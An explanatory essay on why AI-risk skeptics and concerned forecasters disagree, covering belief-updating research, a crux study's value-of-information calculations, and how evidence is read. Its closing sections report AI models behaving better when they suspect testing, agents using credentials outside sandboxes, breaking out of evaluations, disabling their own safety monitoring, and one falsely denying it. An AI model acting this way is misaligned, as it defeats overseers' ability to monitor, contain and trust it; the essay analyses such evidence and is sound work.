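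Depending on the topic and the study, 54% to 68% of people moved toward the evidence and 11% to 25% moved away from it. The share who moved away overstates how often evidence backfires, because few people can give exactly the same rating twice on a 100-point scale. Every participant saw supporting evidence, so nobody knows how many would have given a lower rating the second time without it. The share who moved toward the evidence may also be too high, because some people may have gone along with what they thought the researchers wanted.

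The average liberal moved 20 points in the first study and 15 in the second, compared with 18 and 13 for the average conservative. People with more extreme politics also moved less, but the difference was only 1 to 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extremity. If extreme views made people unable to learn, the difference should have been much larger.

After a lot of work to agree on the measurement, Bowes and colleagues all accepted these numbers but disagreed about what they meant. They expected believers in conservative rigidity and believers in symmetry each to see strong support for their own theory. They had deliberately not decided in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter.

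### What experts do when their forecasts fail

Philip Tetlock, one of the collaborators, had already studied how political experts change their minds for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Unlike the people in the experiments so far, these experts had made predictions that events could prove wrong. Tetlock asked them how confident they were in their own view of a situation, and how likely various outcomes were if that view was right and if a rival view was right. Together, these answers determine how much an expert should change their confidence in that view once the outcome is known.

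Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory. They give some event a 20% chance if the theory is right and an 80% chance if its rival is right. If the event happens, the odds on their theory fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so their confidence should drop to 50%. If it drops only to 75%, they have made a sixth of the change their own estimates imply.

Experts whose forecasts had failed tended to fall short in this way. The investment research firm CXO Advisory lists some of their defenses in its summary of the book: they had been wrong only about the timing, it had been a close call, or they had been unlucky. Any of these can be true, as when a government survives a coup because one officer lost his nerve. But an expert who thought timing or luck might upset a forecast should have allowed for that in the original probability, and can't claim the allowance again afterward.

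How far experts fell short depended on how they thought. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for people who apply one big idea to everything and "foxes" for people who combine many smaller ideas. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, Collins notes that foxes were better at adjusting their beliefs to the evidence. Collins also suspects that many experts answered without much thought and had little at stake, which may have made them look worse than they would have with more time to think.

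Experts did better in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021). 1,096 psychologists read about findings that several laboratories were about to retest, and estimated the probability that each effect was real and large enough to matter. Some also predicted how various results would change their confidence. When they saw the results a year or more later, they changed their beliefs by about as much as they had predicted, though by less than a Bayesian calculation implied for someone who trusted the new results. They showed no sign of judging replications more harshly when that would have protected a belief, and personal investment in a finding didn't seem to make them change their beliefs less.

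The difference from Tetlock's experts may come from the evidence, because people can explain away a political outcome much more easily than a numerical replication result that bears directly on the question.

### How much of this applies to the AI forecasters?

The AI forecasters should have been less likely to polarize than most of these participants, because they spent weeks on the question instead of minutes, they had to state probabilities, and many had good forecasting records. The groups' medians did move somewhat closer together in both 2022 and 2023.

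When people all shift their views slightly in the same direction, they stay about as far apart as they began. A disagreement can therefore last without either side rejecting the evidence or hardening its position in response, which makes the 2023 result less surprising.

We can learn very little about forecasts of extinction from the size of the changes in these experiments, though. A shift of 2.5 points is small on an opinion scale, but it would raise a skeptic's forecast from 0.1% to 2.6%, a 26-fold increase. Survey experiments almost never involve probabilities that low.

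Biased ratings of evidence probably carry over to AI forecasters, since they appear so reliably in experiments, but nobody tested this directly in 2023. A good test would give both camps the same study of, say, whether AI systems deceive their users, with the finding reversed for half of each camp. If concerned forecasters rated the methods higher when the finding was alarming, and skeptics rated them higher when it was reassuring, that would show the bias, but not that either group's forecast was wrong.

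Tetlock's experts are the closest and least encouraging comparison. Their forecasts at least came due, whereas people forecasting a catastrophe by 2100 can say for decades that they were wrong only about the timing. A concerned forecaster can say this after expecting disaster sooner, and a skeptic can say it after expecting some dangerous ability later. Forecasters have fewer excuses on questions that resolve by 2030, provided they say beforehand how each answer would change their minds. The psychologists kept to their predictions when the results were clear, but the concerned forecasters who had said that new AI policies would hardly affect them then cut their forecasts because politicians were paying attention.

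## Which future events would each side accept as evidence?

If the two camps disagree mainly about what AI will do in the next few years, their forecasts should converge as those years pass. Suppose one person gives AI extinction a 1% chance and another gives it 40%, but both would say 90% if AI set off an economic explosion by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely the explosion is, so by 2030 they would almost agree. Rosenberg and colleagues invented this example to illustrate a nearly perfect crux, and spent much of the 2023 study looking for a real one.

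### How the study looked for cruxes

The team narrowed about 250 ideas to 33 ten-minute questions and four longer ones. Three of the longer questions were new versions of ten-minute questions. The fourth was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, the only question that extended beyond 2030.

For each question, participants gave their overall forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 (*p*), the chance that the event would happen (*c*), and their forecast of catastrophe if it did (*y*). The team calculated their forecast if the event didn't happen (*n*), because a consistent person's overall forecast has to be the average of the two:

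n = (p − c × y) / (1 − c)

Most participants seem to have considered everything they could infer from the event, not only its direct effects. For example, a new AI law might make AI safer, but it might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for politicians to act. A participant could therefore raise their forecast of AI risk after the law passed without thinking it was a bad law.

### How much would an answer tell one person?

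*Value of information* (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own forecast. A shocking event can have a low VOI if the person is almost sure it won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" if they would be alarming and "green flags" if they would be reassuring.

They score a move from an old forecast *p* to a new forecast *y* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory:

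D(y, p) = y × log(y / p) + (1 − y) × log((1 − y) / (1 − p))

If *y* is the better forecast, this is how much a person's log score should improve, on average, when they switch to it. (A log score is the logarithm of the probability someone gave to what actually happened, so confident mistakes are very costly.) VOI is the average of this score over the two possible answers:

VOI = c × D(y, p) + (1 − c) × D(n, p)

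In the study's example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, Alice's forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, the forecast must fall to (20% − 35% × 28%) / 65%, or about 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the rise scores 0.00797 and the fall scores 0.00267, so the value of information (VOI) is 35% × 0.00797 + 65% × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

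That number means little by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the maximum possible VOI, which Alice would get from asking an oracle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, the maximum is about 0.217. Alice's question has about 2% of that, which would have put it near the top of the concerned group's list.

They used logarithms because they thought that a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a rise from 15% to 18%. But in their raw formula, the second rise still scores nearly nine times as high. The first rise scores higher only when each score is divided by that person's maximum score, which gives about 5% for the first and 0.8% for the second. The maximum score for someone at 25% is about 70 times that for someone at 0.1%, so the two groups' raw VOI figures aren't really comparable.

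### What the two sides expected

The table shows the median answers to some of the questions. METR, an organization then called ARC Evals, tests whether leading AI systems could cause catastrophes.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (skeptical) | Catastrophe if it happens (concerned) | Catastrophe if it happens (skeptical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
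| The median superforecaster from 2022 puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
| AI deliberately sways a democratic election without human direction | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1% |
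| Developers try to disable an AI that cost $10 million or more after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
| At least two major powers officially declare war on each other, for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
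| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| An enforced international agreement pauses AI research for six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
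| AI can reliably write 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's median was higher than the skeptics' on 30 of the 37 questions about what would happen by 2030, including many about good news, such as new regulations or safety researchers becoming less worried. The skeptics expected fewer dangerous developments and also fewer responses to them. But they still expected AI to improve. They were slightly more optimistic than the concerned group about coding, and their probability that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem was twice as high.

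### What would change each side's mind

The concerned group's best questions for 2030, ranked by median VOI, were whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates, whether major powers would go to war, what METR would find, and whether someone would solve alignment in theory. Alignment is the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. The skeptics' best questions were whether superforecasters would become more worried, whether superforecasters would expect a technology capable of causing extinction, whether AI would sway an election, whether developers would try to disable a power-seeking AI, and whether the United States and China would join an international AI safety body.

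These choices mostly fit each side's earlier arguments. Many skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and doubted that AI would seek power, so lethal technology and real examples of power-seeking would be informative. The concerned group thought safety depended on solving alignment.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two lists don't overlap, apart from each group's interest in whether people like its own members would change their minds, but this depends on ranking questions by raw VOI. The METR question mattered to both sides. It comes eighth on the skeptics' list by raw VOI, but second as a share of the maximum, at 0.90%. Its VOI was low for skeptics because they thought a positive finding was very unlikely. When the team recalculated it with the concerned group's estimates of how likely that finding was, the median skeptic's VOI rose about 120-fold and the question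 came second.

### Whose opinion counts as evidence?

For each side, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The question about whether superforecasters would do so had 1.15% of the maximum value of information (VOI) for the median skeptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant. The same question about alignment researchers had 2.43% of the maximum VOI for the median concerned participant and none for the median skeptic. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the alignment researcher question wouldn't have changed their forecasts. Gus, a skeptic, wrote of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me," and said his response would depend on why they had changed their minds.

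If several people whose judgment you trust change their minds by 2030, it can be reasonable to follow them, because they have probably seen something that would change your mind too. But whether they will change their minds isn't a very useful crux, because it leaves open what that something would be.

The comparison also isn't quite fair to the skeptics. In one question, unworried superforecasters become worried, and in the other, worried researchers become less so. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% probably already thinks the researchers' estimates are much too high, so seeing them halved wouldn't be much of a surprise. A better test would also have measured how skeptics would react if the researchers doubled their estimates, and how the concerned group would react if superforecasters halved theirs.

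The question about a theoretical solution to alignment had a similar problem. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance. It would have lowered the concerned group's median forecast to 2% and left the skeptics' unchanged. But the concerned group would have picked the experts who decided whether the solution worked, so the skeptics may have doubted the judges, the value of a theoretical solution, or both.

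### Questions that made no difference

Six questions had a median VOI of zero in both groups. VOI can't be negative, so at least half of the people who answered in each group wouldn't have changed their forecasts whatever the answer was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data and code, includes an example of such a forecast. Eve, a skeptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 3%, and kept it at 3% for a future in which AI played a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks and a security breach killed or injured at least 100 people. Eve gave a 15% chance that both would happen.

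One of the six questions was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030. Many participants didn't see what growth had to do with catastrophe, though people often treat fast growth as a sign of powerful AI. Some also pointed out that 4% wouldn't be very surprising, since the United States had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

Participants wrote little about required testing, so it's harder to know why it scored zero. A law could require tests without ensuring that they were good or that a failed test would stop a release. This may be why even people who thought testing was important didn't expect to learn much from such a law. The politicization question measured American politics more than AI, since it asked whether supporters of one US party would be at least twice as likely as supporters of the other to call AI a top priority.

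At least one question probably scored low because of its wording. Both sides thought it mattered whether AIs with very different goals would all try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, but a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this scored zero. One concerned participant thought it would be too easy to demonstrate, and another said that everything depended on who was judging.

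### The METR question

*Value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much the answer to a question should shrink the disagreement between two people. It is positive for a convergent crux and negative for a divergent one. To measure how far apart forecasts *a* and *b* are, Rosenberg and colleagues add D(a, b) and D(b, a), which simplifies to:

disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

This multiplies the gap in probability by the gap in log odds. VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known:

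VOD = disagreement now − [w × disagreement if yes + (1 − w) × disagreement if no]

Here *w* is a compromise between the two people's estimates of how likely the event is. The team calculates it by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which means multiplying them and taking the square root.

Counting both versions, the METR question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. No other question was best for more than seven pairs. The METR question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to replicate, gain the resources they needed, and evade deactivation "in the wild". Tests that closely simulated real conditions would count.

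Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group. They are the median pair when pairs are ranked by the share of their disagreement that learning the answer should remove. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. Their odds are 0.176 and 0.460, with a geometric mean of 0.285, which converts to a probability *w* of 22.17%.

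| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If there is such a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If there isn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Average of the two outcomes, using *w* | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

The expected disagreement score falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues say the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, apparently because they took 5.35% off 22.7. But that percentage applies to the disagreement score, which also includes log odds. The weighted average of their stated gaps, 30.33 and 19.2 points, is about 21.7, a reduction of one point, or about 4.5%. Either way, the best crux in the study would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement in place.

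This pair converges only if METR does not find these abilities. If METR does find them, Yael becomes much more worried and the gap widens by more than seven points. If it doesn't, Yael's forecast falls to 19.4%. Blake's forecast barely changes in either case. Yael did not give the 19.4% figure directly, because the team asked only for forecasts that assumed the event had happened.

Yael also has no reason to expect this convergence, because a consistent person can't expect their own forecast to fall on average. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5% chance of a finding, but falls to about 20.9 using Blake's 15%. The 21.7 figure uses the compromise probability, so it doesn't show that only Blake expects the gap to narrow.

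Other pairs would converge more. Flint, a skeptic, gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, from the concerned group, gave it 55%. Learning the answer should remove 23% of their disagreement, again mostly because Riley would become less worried if METR found nothing.

Blake's forecast would rise so little partly because Blake thought the question was too easy to satisfy. Testers might pressure a model into doing something that merely looked dangerous, and Blake said AI was far less likely to do these things unprompted in the wild. Eve suspected that safety organizations had an incentive to report a positive finding. But some skeptics would have taken a positive finding very seriously. Kim gave it only a 0.1% chance, but Kim's forecast would have jumped from 0.02% to 5% if the finding was real, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 260. "An AGI virus is an incredibly scary thing," Kim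 wrote. A few concerned participants would have found a positive finding reassuring.

The other strong convergent crux was whether the computing power needed to match the best result on a major AI benchmark would fall 100-fold within a month. Almost everyone saw such a drop as a bad sign, because it would suggest that AI had learned to improve itself. The concerned group gave it a 15% chance and the skeptics 2%, so here too, most of the expected convergence came from the concerned group becoming less worried if the drop didn't happen.

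Different expectations about what METR will find explain little of the disagreement. A skeptic might forecast a 1% chance of catastrophe after a positive finding and 0.1% otherwise. If this skeptic adopted the concerned group's 25% chance of a positive finding, their overall forecast would be 25% × 1% + 75% × 0.1%, or about 0.3%, which is still far below the concerned group's 25% forecast of catastrophe. Unlike the two people in the made-up example of a perfect crux, the two groups disagree about what the event would mean.

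A single crux can greatly reduce a large disagreement, as an example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows. This contradicts their suggestion that such a crux probably can't exist because people who had one would already disagree less. Their study found no such crux because the two sides disagreed about both how likely most of the events were and what they would mean.

### The question most likely to widen the gap

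The strongest divergent crux was whether, by 2030, at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that they had halved their estimates of AI catastrophe. If that happened, the two sides would move much closer together. The crux still counts as divergent because the calculation gives more weight to the chance that it won't happen, which would move them further apart.

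The median pair for this question is Riley, who forecasts a 30% chance of catastrophe, and Claire, a skeptic who puts it at 0.0000001%. Riley thinks there is a 20% chance that the researchers will halve their estimates. Riley's forecast will fall to 15% if they do and rise to about 33.8% if they don't. Claire puts the chance of that halving at 1% and will keep the same forecast either way.

The geometric mean of their odds gives a compromise probability of only 4.8%, so the expected gap is close to 33.8 points. Rosenberg and colleagues put it at 33.1, apparently by increasing 30 by 10.33%, the rise in the disagreement score. Weighting the two gaps directly gives about 32.9. Riley, who thinks the good news is much more likely than Claire does, would expect the average gap to stay at 30.

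When skeptics barely change their forecasts, as here, the gap depends almost entirely on the concerned person. If that person would find an event alarming and the skeptic thinks it's less likely, VOD tends to be positive, because the compromise probability is lower than the concerned person's own. If the event would be reassuring, the same difference makes VOD negative. This explains much of the study's list. Excluding the question about economic growth by 2070, the six questions with the most negative median VOD were all about things the concerned group would welcome, such as new AI policies, a pause in research or a solution to alignment. If the skeptics are right that these things are unlikely, the concerned group will end up slightly more worried when they don't happen.

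### How reliable are the rankings?

With only eleven people in each group, one or two unusual answers could change a question's rank. To check this, the team repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from its participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The researcher question stayed near the top of the concerned group's list in almost every draw, behind only economic growth by 2070. The superforecaster question ranked above each of the skeptics' other questions in about three-quarters of the draws. Much of the order lower on the skeptics' list seemed to be noise.

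Median forecasts can also be misleading, because each number may come from a different person. A skeptic who gave all the median answers to the METR question would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, and their VOI would be about 80 times the skeptics' median VOI. Flint, the skeptic who had the median VOI, would go only from 1.1% to 1.3%. On politicization, the concerned group's median forecast was 30% if it happened and 17% if it didn't, even though at least half of those who answered wouldn't have changed their forecasts.

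The Forecasting Research Institute notes alongside its data that some participants also changed their overall forecast during the study. The same person may therefore have started from a different forecast on different questions. Some of the answers given in ten minutes seem unreliable. The skeptics gave a 15% chance that the US government would be implementing at least four of twelve proposed AI policies. When they had an hour to consider a similar question with a stricter threshold of at least five, their median was 50%.

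The group rankings may underestimate how informative a well-chosen question could be for a particular person. For each person's best question, the median was 5.3% of the maximum VOI in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. For a skeptic whose forecast is 1%, a VOI of 9.5% of the maximum is like that of an event with a 20% chance of happening that would raise the forecast to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. But choosing the best of up to 37 answers for each person also favors hasty or mistaken answers.

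Perhaps the most important gap is that the team never asked how people would respond to several events together. A skeptic might dismiss a METR finding as the result of a contrived test, but take it much more seriously if AI had also swayed an election and written its own successor. These events would probably share causes, so nobody can simply add up their separate effects. By 2030 forecasters will know the answers to most of these questions, but the study doesn't show how much the combination would change their minds.

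## Why does the same event alarm one forecaster and reassure another?

Two people can agree that an event matters and still disagree about whether it is good or bad news. In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to suppose that by 2030 AI had caused two disasters, the second much larger than the first. The median skeptic would have been far more worried about an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median concerned participant would have been less worried.

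### Two disasters by 2030

To count, the first disaster had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage. The researchers describe this scenario as AIs killing large and increasing numbers of people, but two cyberattacks that killed nobody would also have counted if they did enough damage.

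The table shows the median forecasts of catastrophe from the ten-minute and one-hour versions of this question, alongside three similar questions that participants answered in ten minutes.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if it doesn't | Skeptical, if it happens | Skeptical, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two disasters (ten minutes) | 37% | 23.3% | 0.32% | 0.1% |
| Two disasters (one hour) | 17% | 23.4% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
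| One disaster | 32% | 22% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| AI keeps up a deception of human experts | 18% | 21.3% | 0.22% | 0.1% |
| AI sways an election without human direction | 20% | 20.9% | 1% | 0.1% |

With more time, the concerned group's answer changed direction and the skeptics' answer quadrupled. The gap between the two groups' post-disaster forecasts shrank from about 116-fold to 13-fold.

The extra time may not be the only reason. In May the team clarified what would count in the longer version. AI drones in the war in Ukraine wouldn't, because similar violence could have happened without them, but an attack by a terrorist who used AI to build a much deadlier bioweapon would. Someone who had first pictured an AI turning on people might then have pictured a terrorist attack, which would be weaker evidence that AI will escape human control.

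Another check suggests these answers were shaky. If two such disasters happened, the second would nearly always be enough to count as the "one disaster" in the table. The concerned group gave one disaster a 17% chance and, after an hour's thought, gave two a 5% chance. Together with the forecasts in the table, this implies a 38% chance of catastrophe after a disaster with no larger one following it, but only 17% after two. It's hard to see why fewer disasters should make catastrophe twice as likely. Perhaps no single participant believed this, but the mismatch is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures.

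Still, it can make sense to be reassured by a disaster if such disasters are more likely in a future without an existential catastrophe than in a future with one. If we treat each group's one-hour medians as a single person's beliefs, the concerned person must give the two disasters a 3.7% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 5.4% chance if it isn't. The skeptic must give them a 3.2% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 0.25% chance if it isn't.

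On these numbers, the two people nearly agree about how often such disasters would come before a catastrophe. They disagree about a century without one, in which the concerned person thinks serious AI disasters may still happen and the skeptic expects almost none. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the ten-minute answers for a future with a catastrophe were 14% and 0.6%. But in both versions, the concerned group thought disasters were much more likely in a safe future than the skeptics did.

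Rosenberg and colleagues explain the skeptics' reaction similarly. Skeptics tended to argue that AI was unlikely to do much harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of danger. Two growing disasters would prove them wrong on both points, because the second would show that the response to the first had failed.

Many concerned participants already expected dangerous AI, so they would learn less about that from the disasters. But they might learn that humanity gets a warning it can survive and act on. Some forecasters made this argument in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. They expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any AI disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

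### Is it good news when a test finds a dangerous ability?

Participants explained their reasoning more fully on the METR question, which was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. Most skeptics would have become at least slightly more worried after such a finding. Five of the eleven concerned participants would have raised their forecasts by 5 to 20 percentage points, but two would have lowered theirs substantially.

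The main reason for alarm was that the finding would mean powerful AI was arriving sooner. Xander, from the concerned group, went from 35% to 45% for this reason. Zoe, from the same group, would have been a little less worried, because the finding would show that people were testing AI well enough to discover such behavior by 2030. Others thought the finding would prompt new policies, or that surviving the test would show people could contain a dangerous system.

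Riley wrote that the finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but also shorten timelines. "I don't know how it all washes out," Riley added, though the finding would have raised Riley's forecast from 30% to 35%. A skeptic, James, also expected people to strengthen their safeguards after a positive finding. James pointed out that the AI might barely have the three abilities, and that the question did not require it to harm anyone or be able to improve itself.

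Ume gave the most extreme answer, putting the risk of catastrophe at 60% but saying a positive finding would have lowered it to 3%. Ume doubted that anyone would test such abilities in a sufficiently open environment. If someone did, and the AI showed what it could do, Ume thought it was probably an aligned system cooperating with its testers, because a dangerous one would have to be clever enough to pass the test, too weak to cause a catastrophe, and foolish enough to reveal itself.

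By dropping from 60% to 3%, Ume treated the finding as almost 50 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Kim, a skeptic, treated it as about 260 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Ume's reasoning makes some sense, because an AI that reveals its abilities is less frightening than one that hides them. But such a large drop depends on being nearly certain about how testers behave. A single careless laboratory could test a dangerous system in the open, and the finding would then mean something very different.

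### Would explosive growth be a good sign?

Concerned participants gave a 15% to 75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070. Skeptics gave a 0.1% to 11.2% chance, so the two groups' forecasts did not overlap.

They were less clearly divided over what such growth would mean. Ten participants would have raised their forecasts of catastrophic risk, eight would have lowered them, and four wouldn't have changed them.

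| Effect of the growth on the forecast of catastrophe | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 5 |
| Lower | 6 | 2 |
| No change | 0 | 4 |

Vincent and Stella differed widely, though both were in the concerned group. Vincent forecast a 60% chance of catastrophe if explosive growth occurred and 13.9% if it didn't. He argued that economically useful AI and AI that could end the world probably have a lot in common, so such growth would suggest that very powerful systems existed.

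Stella forecast a 1% chance of catastrophe with the growth and 19.8% without it. Under the rules, output from AI outside human control didn't count, so the growth could happen only if people had learned to control very capable AI. Stella thought the most likely path to catastrophe from there was contrived, because a later, stronger system would have to defeat methods that had worked on earlier ones, and the earlier systems would have to fail to help people find new methods.

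Judging from their answers, Vincent's overall forecast was about 30% and Stella's about 10%. Explosive growth would widen the gap from 20 percentage points to 59. Without explosive growth, Stella would become the more worried of the two.

The rules made growth look reassuring for another reason. If AI killed everyone before any year of explosive growth, the answer would be no, so a yes rules out every catastrophe that comes before the growth. That matters a lot to someone who expects danger as soon as AI becomes very powerful. Xander, for example, thought such growth would mean that AI far more capable than people had almost certainly arrived and that humanity had survived the year, so the risk would fall to "maybe 25%".

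Two of the skeptics who cared most about this question also disagreed. Ash would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.5%, while Dean would have lowered theirs from 1% to 0.7%. Flint saw no link, because they thought any extinction would come from serious misalignment, regardless of the state of the economy.

Group medians hide much of this disagreement. The concerned group's median forecast was 26% with the growth and about 20% without it, which suggests that the growth would alarm the group, but it would have reassured six of its eleven members.

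People did agree on whether some other events would raise or lower their concern. Everyone in the concerned group would have been more worried if an AI, unasked, had written and deployed software that was better at writing AI, or if a robot had assembled a complicated model car from ordinary instructions. Those events are mostly evidence of what AI can do. A disaster that people survive, a successful test or a year of controlled growth is also evidence of how well people are coping, and a forecaster who gives that more weight can reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from one who focuses on what AI can do.

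### The same words, different events

Alex Lawsen suggested to the researchers that participants may also have been imagining different events when they answered the same question. Asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person may picture it holding off powerful governments, while someone who thinks dangerous AI is very unlikely may picture an incident that barely meets the question's criteria. The two could give very different answers even if they would react the same way to any particular incident.

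For example, suppose two people agree that a positive METR finding from a contrived test should not change their forecasts, while one from an AI acting unprompted would be 20 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The skeptic thinks that if no catastrophe is coming, 95% of positive findings would be contrived. Averaging over both kinds gives a likelihood ratio of about 2, so a positive finding raises the skeptic's forecast only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The concerned person thinks half would be contrived under the same assumption, which gives a ratio of 10.5. They disagree about which kind of finding to expect, although they seem to disagree about what a finding would mean. If an AI did act unprompted, the skeptic's forecast would rise to about 2%.

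This makes hypothetical questions a poor guide to how people will react to real events. Once something has happened, both sides can usually find out what kind of event it was, so some of the disagreement should disappear.

Three disputes from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a lot of disagreement can remain. They can't show how often real events divide people, because events that everyone reads the same way cause fewer disputes. The people and organizations involved also don't fit neatly into the 2023 camps. Most of them work on AI safety, and the company that published the most reassuring test results also warns about AI risk.

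### Low rates of bad behavior from models that suspect a test

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new AI model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security (November 2026) reported some of the evidence in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

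The new model also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute wrote, "Alignment is not solved," and argued that people therefore need to be able to see what AI systems are doing.

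Forecasters agree that the rate was low and that the model often suspected a test, but they disagree about why it behaved well. If training made it less inclined to break rules, it should behave equally well in real use. But if it behaved well because it thought someone was grading it, the 3.1% rate is weak evidence of what it will do when it thinks nobody is.

The numbers fit either explanation. If Mythos 5.2 were as inclined to misbehave as Mythos 5 but held back whenever it suspected a test, it would have to hold back in about 92% of the scenarios where Mythos 5 misbehaved. That seems possible, since AISI found that it considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases. But AISI's figure comes from different tests, and a model can consider that possibility without believing it. A well-behaved model could also consider it without changing its behavior.

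Another reassuring result from Anthropic is that its model Opus 5.5 misbehaved at almost the same low rate, 3.3%, and apparently less often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. But models often don't disclose such suspicions, which weakens this evidence. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes AISI's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model could identify 80% of evaluations correctly, up from 72% for its predecessor, but it disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

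Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reads such evidence as a warning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behavior, while adding awareness reduced it. Apollo Research (2026) wrote in May that this awareness "undermines the evidentiary basis for evaluations". It expects the problem to become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at hiding what they know.

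If Apollo Research is right, a very low rate of bad behavior from a very capable model is only slightly reassuring, and a sudden fall in the rate could be a bad sign. But not every good result is suspicious. Someone who treats bad results as proof of danger and good results as proof of concealment has stopped learning from the tests, as the analysts did when they took the absence of weapons in Iraq as evidence that Iraq was hiding them.

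Hobbhahn's experiments suggest a way to test which explanation is right. Researchers could repeat Anthropic's tests on Mythos 5.2 while suppressing its awareness of being tested. The reassuring explanation would be much more plausible if the rate stayed near 3%, while Anthropic's result would lose most of its value as evidence if the rate rose toward 39%. Altering the model's internal workings to do this might also change its behavior in other ways, so researchers should compare the results with records of what the model does in real use.

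### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

An AI agent carries out long tasks with little supervision. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June. On October 20, the company described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it.

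OpenAI said its AI agents may have disabled their own monitoring out of "benign" over-persistence, meaning they were trying too hard to finish their work, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026). The company also admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) was more pessimistic about the summer's incidents, in which agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems. Developers responded by locking their systems down. Verma argued that this doesn't solve the main problem, because people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

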